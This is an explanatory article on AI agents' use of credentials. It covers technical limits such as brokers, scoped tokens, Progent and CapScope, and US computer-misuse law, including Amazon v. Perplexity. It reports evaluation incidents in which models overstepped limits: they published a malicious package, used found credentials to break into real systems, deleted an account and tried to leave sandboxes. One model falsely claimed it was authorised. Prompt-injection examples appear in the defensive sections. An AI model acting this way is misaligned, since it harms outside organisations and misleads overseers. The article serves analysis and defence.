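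In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account of three incidents. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. All four began as security exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. The prompts also did not specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public products.

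In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to get the exercise's fictional company to install it. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had installed it by then. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked its credentials to the model. The model used them to enter the security company's live database.

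In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept calling all of this a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% of it as real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and its researchers weakly suspect, based on the model's internal activity, that it had doubts it didn't write down.

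Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, identified the company as real, and attacked it anyway, downloading user records and deleting an account. When Anthropic paused copies of the run and asked whether the model was authorised to use the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, it always answered that it had no authorisation.

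Anthropic also replayed the moment of discovery with small changes to what the model saw:

| What the researchers added | How often Opus 4.7 went on to use the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | About 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it reading only |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

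Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference because the model already knew it was, but evidence about permission made a large difference. In its reasoning, the model had treated the site as part of the exercise because the site shared the target's name and the model could reach it. This confuses being able to access a system with being allowed to, and an agent could make the same mistake with a forgotten API key that happens to work.

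In the other two incidents, the models also used credentials they had found. An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched nearby machines on the internet and broke into some of them with passwords and access tokens. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it found a password in a file on an outside organisation's machine, used it to gain administrator access and collected more credentials.

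Anthropic changed its view of these events between July and September. In July it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. When Anthropic replayed the research model's decision to stop, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

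Configuration errors don't explain every incident. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems right for the most extreme actions, but a model could also act as if whatever works is allowed outside a hacking exercise. Anthropic was also investigating its own models, and has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to examine the incidents separately.

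### What newer models do better

A better model can reduce overreach, though unevenly, but it can't protect a token stolen from a supplier's server. Anthropic built simulated tests based on the incidents. One was a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Another gave the models ordinary software tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or escaping a sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in.

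| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox have become much rarer in the newest models, but harmful actions in the hacking exercise have not declined in the same way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic advises caution about the exact rates because the testing software was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The two newest models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

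Sonnet 4.6 has the highest figure in the sandbox column, although it was the most careful of the eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested. This is probably because every task in their study had a safe solution, whereas the sandbox tasks had none. A model that chooses a more limited tool when that tool is sufficient may still cross a boundary when there is no other way to complete the task. Someone choosing an agent for a literature search should therefore consider how it behaves when it can't get a paper.

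General safety training doesn't stop agents from choosing more access than they need. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. Some training can also make misuse more likely. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged it to cheat on tasks, and in 38% of simulated runs it attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, in part with a stolen service token. None of the regular models did. The simulation was a simplified copy of a real incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

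Reminders can help, but their effect fades quickly. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident and reminded the model to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came just before its next action, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The same pattern appeared in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. If the student tells her agent at the outset to use only the publisher's API, the agent may be hundreds of steps past that instruction by the time a download fails.

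## Technical limits on what an agent can do with a credential

Most technical limits on agents are outside the model, because ordinary software applies a rule to the last request exactly as it did to the first, which a reminder to the model doesn't guarantee. The model proposes an action, and a separate program that the model can't rewrite controls whether it is carried out.

### Credential brokers and vaults

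A credential broker keeps the secret and makes the authenticated call for the agent. The student's agent would ask the broker for an article by its identifier. The broker would check the request against its rules, add her API key, send the request to the publisher and return the article. The key never enters the text the model is working on, so it can't end up in a transcript or a published script.

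*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, describes a simple way to keep keys away from agents. Each agent runs in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, and a separate container beside it, the proxy, holds all the keys. The agent sends its requests to a local address, where the proxy adds the key and forwards them. The proxy also limits how often the agent may call, which destinations it may reach and how much it may send. An audit of the existing agents had found keys scattered across start-up scripts and settings files, some of which any user of the machine could read.

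An attacker who takes over such an agent can still send requests through the proxy but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The broker becomes a more attractive target, though, because one that serves many customers stores credentials for all of them. In the Drift theft, the intruder reached a similar store, where the company kept its customers' tokens.

Vaults, which keep secrets encrypted and away from the agent's code, are common in large companies. Some now also issue credentials that expire quickly. Otsuka and colleagues mention that HashiCorp's Vault can give running programs their own short-lived identities. But a vault no longer protects a secret once the agent receives it. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software still handles secrets in ad hoc ways.

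In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) also restrict the form of the request. Their agent gets permission for particular kinds of call in a fixed format, and the permission is tied to one session so that nobody can replay the call in another. They have built a prototype but have so far published only a plan for testing it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the keys in hardware, with a separate key for each service and a mandate that the user signs.

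### Tokens, ceilings and checks on each call

The broker can hold a narrow, short-lived token instead of a permanent key, which limits the damage if the token leaks. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a demonstration website where users set what each of their agents may see. An agent's session key lasts two hours, one hour or five minutes, depending on how much the user trusts the agent. The website enforces the limits itself, so they apply even if the agent's software is faulty. According to Kim and Kim, most shopping sites have no such settings.

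A token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, even if circumstances change. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes attaching conditions to the delegation and evaluating them at each request. For example, an agent might be able to read an employee's mailbox only while it runs inside the company's network.

A permission ceiling limits what an agent may do in its current task, even if the credential allows more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's lasting identity. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels for setting limits: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what the agent asks the tool to do, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. For the student, the third level matters most because the tool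 that downloads the papers on her list can also download every other paper on the platform.

Parkinson and colleagues propose ruling out the lethal trifecta with a ceiling that forbids any session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send things out or change them. Below the ceiling, an agent can borrow extra permissions for a limited time by drawing on a budget that refills. The system deducts more from the budget as the session gets closer to the forbidden combination, multiplying the deduction by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three properties that the session has. The multiplier is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. It would be infinite for all three, so the system refuses.

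The properties stay with the session even after a permission expires. Under this rule, the student's agent couldn't open her unpublished notes because it already has the other two properties. That seems sensible for a download job but awkward for an agent meant to compare the papers with her notes. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the proposal.

A runtime check then compares each call with the permissions before the call takes effect. The check needs to cover the call's details as well as the tool's name. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, add that it should also cover where those details came from. A user's request may determine where data goes, but text from a document should not have that authority.

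### Caps and revocation

Rate caps limit how fast an agent can act, and budgets limit how many calls it can make or how much money it can spend. Neither checks whether a call is harmful. *AGENTCAP* (2026) compared a full system that checks each request to a simpler one that had only a time limit and a budget. The full system finished the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls. The simpler one let eight calls through before its budget ran out.

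Caps also fail if each agent has its own. Five sub-agents that each obey a limit of one request a second can together send the publisher five requests a second. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), describes a user who wants one item and an agent that passes the job to two others, each allowed to buy one. Both obey their limits, and the user gets two items. A shared counter prevents this if it checks what is left and reserves it in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last item.

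Retries cause a similar problem. If a purchase times out, the shop may or may not have completed it. Conventional software repeats the request with the same reference number, which lets a shop that supports this recognise the duplicate. An AI agent may instead change the order or try another tool, in which case the shop treats the retry as a new purchase. Zhou and Zhang propose keeping the amount reserved until the shop confirms whether the first purchase went through.

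Revocation stops future calls, but it can't recall an email the agent has sent or delete an article saved on its disk. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, handles requests already waiting in a queue by giving every approval a version number. If the system approves a trade under version 41 and then lowers the agent's trading limit, the current version becomes 42 and the waiting trade fails its final check. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker.

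An agent can also keep a permission it no longer needs, even if the system checks every call correctly. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this leftover access as something to measure separately, since a log of correctly approved calls doesn't reveal it.

### One paper through the chain

Suppose the student gives her agent a list of 400 articles, and a broker holds a token for the publisher's article API. The ceiling allows the agent to read those 400 articles through the API and save them in one folder. The agent may make one request a second and at most 440 in total, which leaves room for errors.

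The agent asks for article 17. The runtime check finds the article on the list, and the shared counter records one request. The broker confirms that she hasn't cancelled the job, adds the token and sends the request. The publisher checks the token's signature, scope and expiry time and returns the article, which the broker passes to the agent. Other requests turn out differently:

| What the agent asks for | Result | What decides it |
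|---|---|---|
| Article 212 again, after a server error | Passes | The counter records another request |
| Article 213 through the library proxy, after the API fails twice | Refused | The task ceiling, which covers only the API |
| An article that isn't on the list, because hidden text in a paper told the agent to fetch it | Refused | The runtime check; the token alone would have opened it |
| A web request carrying her notes to an unknown site | Refused | The broker's list of allowed destinations |
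| Five articles at once, through five sub-agents | Delayed | The shared rate cap |
| Article 311, after she cancels the job | Refused | The broker's check that the permission is current |

All of this depends on the broker being the agent's only route to external services. If the agent can also control the browser in which she is logged in to the library, it can fetch article 213 there, and the request will bypass the entire chain.

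It also helps that she supplied a list. If she had asked for "the main papers on coral bleaching", nobody could have limited the agent's access to the 400 identifiers beforehand, because the agent would have had to search to find out which papers it needed.

### Three systems and their results

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by letting the rules change during the task. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. After each result, it can propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the current ones don't. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow no such call. Otherwise, they need approval.

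In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs approval for more tools. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The instruction may fool the model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding, but the solver will identify that rule as an expansion.

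Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which has ten kinds of agent. The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before.

These tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates were therefore due more to the model that wrote the rules than to the solver, whose warnings had no effect. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model. Against Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without protection and 0.5% with it. In a more recent comparison on AgentDojo, *AGENTCAP* blocked attacks as well as Progent and completed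 more tasks.

Progent checks structured tool calls but can't yet check clicks on a screen, so it wouldn't help with an agent that works through the student's browser. Some other systems cover browsers. Zhou and Zhang describe one, ceLLMate, that intercepts the web requests a browser sends.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) introduces CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets the maximum permissions at the start of a task. A language model is given the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary software checks the prediction and freezes the permissions before any agent reads a file. Each sub-agent then gets only part of those permissions.

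Suppose a malicious test file prints an official-looking instruction to replace a security key. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads the instruction but has no permission to edit the program. A separate sub-agent that doesn't run the tests has that permission.

Bouras and colleagues set agents to repair five small Python programs, with malicious instructions hidden in five kinds of place. They ran 75 trials under each of four arrangements:

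| Limits on the agents | Malicious action took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| Permissions for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list hardly helped, because the malicious actions looked like ordinary work on the project. Separate permissions for each agent made the largest difference, but agents with them took more than twice as long on average as unrestricted agents, partly because they kept retrying actions that CapScope had blocked. Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the predicted ceiling left out permission to edit the program. In three others, the agents had fixed the program but ran out of time. The experiment used one model and small tasks, so a long literature search might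 produce many more wrong refusals.

Of the three, *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to something a private user could adopt, because it works with the OAuth scopes that services already offer. It acts as a broker for the user's accounts. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers it, prompts the user to approve any not yet granted, and forwards only the calls that fit within those scopes.

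Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Dropbox and Zoom. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models reached only 70–83% of the optimum and open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope's calculation also identified six real connectors with more permissions than they needed, and it added 1–7% to running time. The evaluation measured permissions, delay and user effort, but it doesn't report a rate of blocked attacks, so MiniScope can't be compared with Progent and CapScope on that measure.

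Even those two rates aren't comparable with each other, because the tasks, models and attacks differ. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and argue that tests should also count wrong refusals, delays and the burden on users. None of the three evaluations involved a publisher's platform.

### What still gets through

A broker will carry out a bad request if the rules allow it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop an attacker from prompting extra calls within a scope the user has approved. CapScope has the same weakness in a narrower form, because an agent that is allowed to edit a file can make a malicious edit to it.

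Coarse scopes make this worse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, a system that instead turns the user's request into a signed description of the exact operations required. In tests on AgentDojo and the agent program OpenClaw, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call.

It isn't always clear which scope is the narrowest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the published permissions for 517 Google APIs. When an operation accepts any of several scopes, Google leaves the choice to the developer. Two scopes may each be enough for a task but also grant access that the other doesn't, in which case "least privilege" doesn't determine which one to choose.

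A precise rule can also lose detail before it reaches the service. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The rules record this correctly, but the system turns them into a token that only specifies permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the token and would deliver any message to anyone, unless the broker enforces the limits on what the agent can send and to whom.

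Rules written by a model may be wrong from the start. In CapScope's tests, some permissions were wider than the job needed. Hidden text also sometimes influenced how the main agent described a job to a sub-agent, which affected the permissions the sub-agent received. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt can also lead a system to request more access than a task needs.

Calculating exactly which permissions a plan needs doesn't show that the plan is a good one. The student's agent could analyse the papers on her laptop or upload them to a hosted service. Both plans might produce the same review using only the permissions they need, but the second gives the papers to another company. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan.

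Agents can also acquire new access during a task. If the download stalls, the student's agent might register for a developer account and receive another API key. A spending cap wouldn't prevent this because the account is free. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to spend twenty dollars on a cloud computer with read-only access to data. The price, payment and order are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential.

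Zhu and Wang propose a broker that quarantines any resource the agent acquires, establishes from the provider's records what the resource can do, and only then decides whether the agent may use it. Their model accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events they had prepared and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It assumes that every new resource passes through the broker and that the provider's records are complete. The second assumption may not hold across a dozen publishers.

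Restricting a credential by purpose is even harder. A licence may let the student read an article but forbid her to process it with an AI tool, while the token in her agent's request shows only that the agent may read articles. Someone could add a field for the purpose, but the publisher would have to trust what the agent entered, because a download for a permitted use looks the same as one for a forbidden use. Once the article is on her laptop, no broker or token controls what she does with it.

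## Computer-misuse law and agents that use a customer's login

A broker can limit the student's agent to the job she gave it, but it can't determine whether the publisher has to allow agents at all. She may have a valid login and want the agent to use it, even though the publisher has written to the agent's maker to say that its software must stay away. If the agent logs in anyway, it enters her account with her consent but against the publisher's wishes. Entering a computer system without authorisation is a crime in most countries, so whether the agent's access is legal may depend on whose authorisation counts.

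American courts have dealt with this most directly, in a fight over who may shop on Amazon.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a company that suffers losses can sue. It protects almost any machine on the internet, because it covers computers used in interstate or foreign commerce. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a company must prove in a civil claim of the kind Amazon brought. The defendant must have:

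1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation they had,
3. and so obtained information
4. from a protected computer,
5. causing at least $5,000 of loss within one year.

Most of the argument about agents concerns the first two elements. Wu observes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the parties in earlier cases rarely disputed who had accessed the computer and instead fought over whether that person had permission.

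California's version, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it.

### Three earlier cases

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the closest precedent. Power ran a rival social network, and its users let it into their Facebook accounts. Facebook told Power by letter to stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that after that, the users' consent was no longer enough. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if customers shared their credentials willingly.

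The court compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank has thrown him out and banned him, the friend's permission isn't enough to let him back in. Power lost because Facebook had told it directly to stay out, but the court also held that breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the CFAA.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use, although his department's policy forbade such searches. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the test is whether a person can enter a given part of a system, and he could. Lawyers call this the "gates" test. In a footnote, the court left open whether contracts and policies can count as gates, or only technical barriers.

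In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles, which anyone could view without logging in. The Ninth Circuit concluded, at a preliminary stage, that "without authorisation" probably applies only to systems that require permission to enter, such as those protected by a password. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

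In Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, the law professor Orin Kerr reads *Power Ventures* and *hiQ* together to mean that a service's objections matter only for access that requires a login. On that reading, an agent that compares public prices carries much less legal risk than one that signs in to a customer's account.

Kerr adds that many shops now ask for an account mainly to track customers or calculate postage, and it isn't clear that such a login marks off a private space. A subscription journal is probably a simpler case, because the reader needs the login to get the article at all.

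### How Comet shops

Comet is a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. It runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the chain of communication as the appeals court understood it. When a customer asks for a product on Amazon:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon, as any browser would.
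2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers work out the next step and send an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends any resulting request to Amazon.

On this account, Amazon's servers communicate only with the customer's computer, even though Perplexity's servers chose many of the steps.

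Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its agents could not use the shop. Perplexity chose not to disclose the agent in Comet's user-agent string, the short label with which a browser identifies itself. Amazon still blocked the Assistant for a time. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop using agents "to covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November.

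### The injunction and its reversal

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. Such an order applies until a case is decided. Following *Power Ventures*, the judge found that the Assistant entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Mondaq reports that the order barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

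The injunction never took effect because Judge Chesney allowed a week for an emergency appeal and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the appeals hearing in June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

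On 4 August a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion addresses access but does not decide authorisation. Smith first considered whether Perplexity's own computers had entered Amazon's, and found that "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers". EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, notes that the court called the group's description of the system the clearest.

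The judges then considered whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The customer was the person using it. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges held that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

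Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't by itself settle who used it, because a company can use a tool as well as a customer can. The result depends on the finding that screenshots and instructions aren't enough. Amazon had contested this point, arguing that Perplexity's servers were hardly passive when they directed the Assistant through password-protected pages. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that software makers who do too much for their users will at some point become the legally relevant actor, but that this line is "undefined and currently invisible".

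The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in civil CFAA cases because the same words define the crime. If Perplexity were the intruder, customers who asked it to shop for them could be guilty of conspiracy or aiding a crime. The judges thought it unlikely Congress intended this.

Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason, although the CDAFA defines access more broadly. The judges said the focus was still on the person "accessing or causing the access", who was the customer. This is less convincing than the federal holding, because a server that directs a browser to open a checkout page arguably causes access to that page.

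Finally, the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that they considered a worse shopping experience an abstract harm and thought customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame the Assistant for it.

### What the ruling leaves open

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They considered only what Amazon was likely to prove on the evidence collected so far. They did not decide whether Amazon's permission was necessary, or whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gains access. They also left tort claims open, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users".

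*Power Ventures* also remains good law. The panel distinguished it by noting that the earlier court had assumed, without discussion, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers.

Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow its rulings. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points to a case in which the airline Ryanair sued the travel company Booking over data taken from the login-protected part of its website. Booking argued that the CFAA applies only to the party that accesses the site. The federal court in Delaware let the claim proceed, and in 2024 a jury found that Booking had induced another company to access the site. The judge later overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 of loss. An agent's maker that tells a customer's browser what to do might face a similar argument in Delaware.

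### Since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon then disputed the facts behind the August ruling. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, a day after it began blocking Meta's Muse agent. In the complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers worked. The allegation is unproven, but it concerns the weakest point in Perplexity's position. If Amazon can prove that those servers did more than exchange screenshots and instructions with the customer's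 computer, the ruling's reasoning may no longer protect Comet.

The anti-hacking claims appear to have survived. EPIC's *Bloomberg Law*, a post of 3 December 2026, quotes the privacy group's senior counsel, Megan Iorio, who called a "decision to allow the anti-hacking claims" dangerous. She was commenting for a news story headlined "Amazon Ruling Gives Online Retailers a Boost Against AI Shoppers". The post names neither the court nor the defendant, but the trial court has probably let Amazon's amended claims against Perplexity go forward. Such a decision would mean only that Amazon's allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. It would also mean that the August ruling did not end the case.

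### Whose permission should count?

The Ninth Circuit decided only the question of access, so it did not choose between the service's permission and the user's. Judge Chesney's order relies on the service's permission. The argument for this is that the service owns the servers and has to deal with any fraud or damage, as the bank does in the shotgun example. The drawback is that any website could make a competitor's product a federal offence by sending a letter. Wu points out that Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, completes purchases on other retailers' sites. Under the rule Amazon wants, those retailers could send Amazon the same kind of letter.

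If the user's permission determines whether access is authorized, she may enter her account with any software she likes. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout. Wu finds support for this view in *Van Buren*, arguing that an objection to an agent restricts how a customer enters her account, not whether she may enter it.

The strongest authority for it may be *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), which is also closer to the student's situation than any shopping case. Rimini, a support company, used automated tools to download Oracle's support materials for customers licensed to have them. Oracle's terms prohibited this method. The Ninth Circuit held that taking data by a prohibited method doesn't violate the CDAFA when the taking itself is generally permitted. The decision applied state law and predates agents like these, but an agent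 that downloads articles the student can already access looks similar to Rimini's tools.

However, the user's permission needs limits. Otherwise, a company that stores a million customers' passwords could use them for its own market research and say that every customer had agreed to let it in.

Kerr's agency test, first published in 2016, avoids this. A person who logs in with someone else's credentials has the account holder's authorisation if, and only if, they are acting as that person's agent. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect students' assignments. While collecting them, she had the same right to use the account as Kerr did. A man who paid a customer's employee for a password to enrich himself had no more right to enter than a thief. Kerr takes the idea from trespass law, where an employee who had a key to feed his employer's pets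 became a trespasser when he used it to enter for another reason.

A service can see the login but not the user's instructions to the agent. Wu proposes that courts presume the agent was acting for its user unless the service shows that the agent's maker used the session for its own purposes. The service can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain any other evidence through the courts. This favors makers, because a service would often have to sue before it could get the evidence it needed.

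The choice of test matters more for some designs than for others:

| Design | If the service's permission decides | If the user's permission decides | Under Kerr's test | After the August ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's browser | Unauthorised once the service tells the maker to stop | Authorised | Authorised while it does her task | The user accesses the service; the maker doesn't |
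| Agent in the maker's cloud, with stored passwords | The same | Authorised until she withdraws consent | Authorised for her tasks, but not for the maker's own purposes | Not covered |
| Agent running unattended for days | The same, including when the objection comes halfway through | Authorised as long as her consent still applies | Authorised only for steps that belong to the task | Depends on where it runs and how far the maker controls it |

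The cloud design is most exposed to *Power Ventures*. The maker's computers contact the service directly, so the main reason for the August decision doesn't apply. Cooley warns that agents carry more risk when they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. Yet more and more agents run in the cloud, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which has its own virtual computer.

Oddly, the agent maker's exposure to a hacking claim could therefore depend on whether the browser ran on the student's laptop or in a data centre, even if she sent the same agent to the same publisher for the same 400 papers. Location gives courts something definite to examine and fits the CFAA's focus on entry, but it has little to do with whether anyone was harmed or deceived. Kerr's test gives more sensible results for both designs.

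### Agents that run while nobody watches

An agent that works for days raises a further problem, because the CFAA requires intentional access. Suppose that on the third night the student's agent finds a colleague's API key on a shared disk and uses it to open a database the student has never heard of. No person intended this access, but it is unauthorised under all three tests. The database's owner hasn't agreed, the colleague hasn't agreed, and the agent isn't acting for the colleague.

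Lawyers faced this problem in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general view that the companies probably hadn't violated the CFAA, partly because no person had decided to break in. Some people cited Robert Morris as a counterexample. In 1988 Morris released a program that accidentally brought down parts of the early internet, and a court convicted him under the CFAA. But he had intended the program to enter other people's computers and misjudged only how much damage it would do.

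An agent's break-in may therefore be clearly unauthorised even though nobody can be held responsible for it under the CFAA. That would change if the student saw in the agent's log the next morning what it had done and let it carry on. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to hold AI companies liable for such hacks under the CFAA, through the Federal Trade Commission's rules or with new federal legislation.

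### Where this leaves the user

The August ruling protects the maker because the judges said that the customer does the accessing. A service could in principle respond by accusing the customer of unauthorised access, which the judges did not rule out.

Such a claim would face serious obstacles if she did only what she was already allowed to do in her own account. Under *Power Ventures*, breaking terms of use is not enough for liability. The Court in *Van Buren* was reluctant to turn violations of workplace and website rules into crimes, and the August panel applied lenity partly to protect users. Her position would be much weaker, and closer to that of the man the bank had banned, if the service had closed her account or told her personally to stay away and she then sent the agent back in through another account.

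An ordinary customer is more likely to lose an account than to face prosecution. IAPP notes that Amazon's rules on agents apply to the users who deploy them, and that Amazon suspended some customers' accounts before reversing course.

### Britain and the European Union

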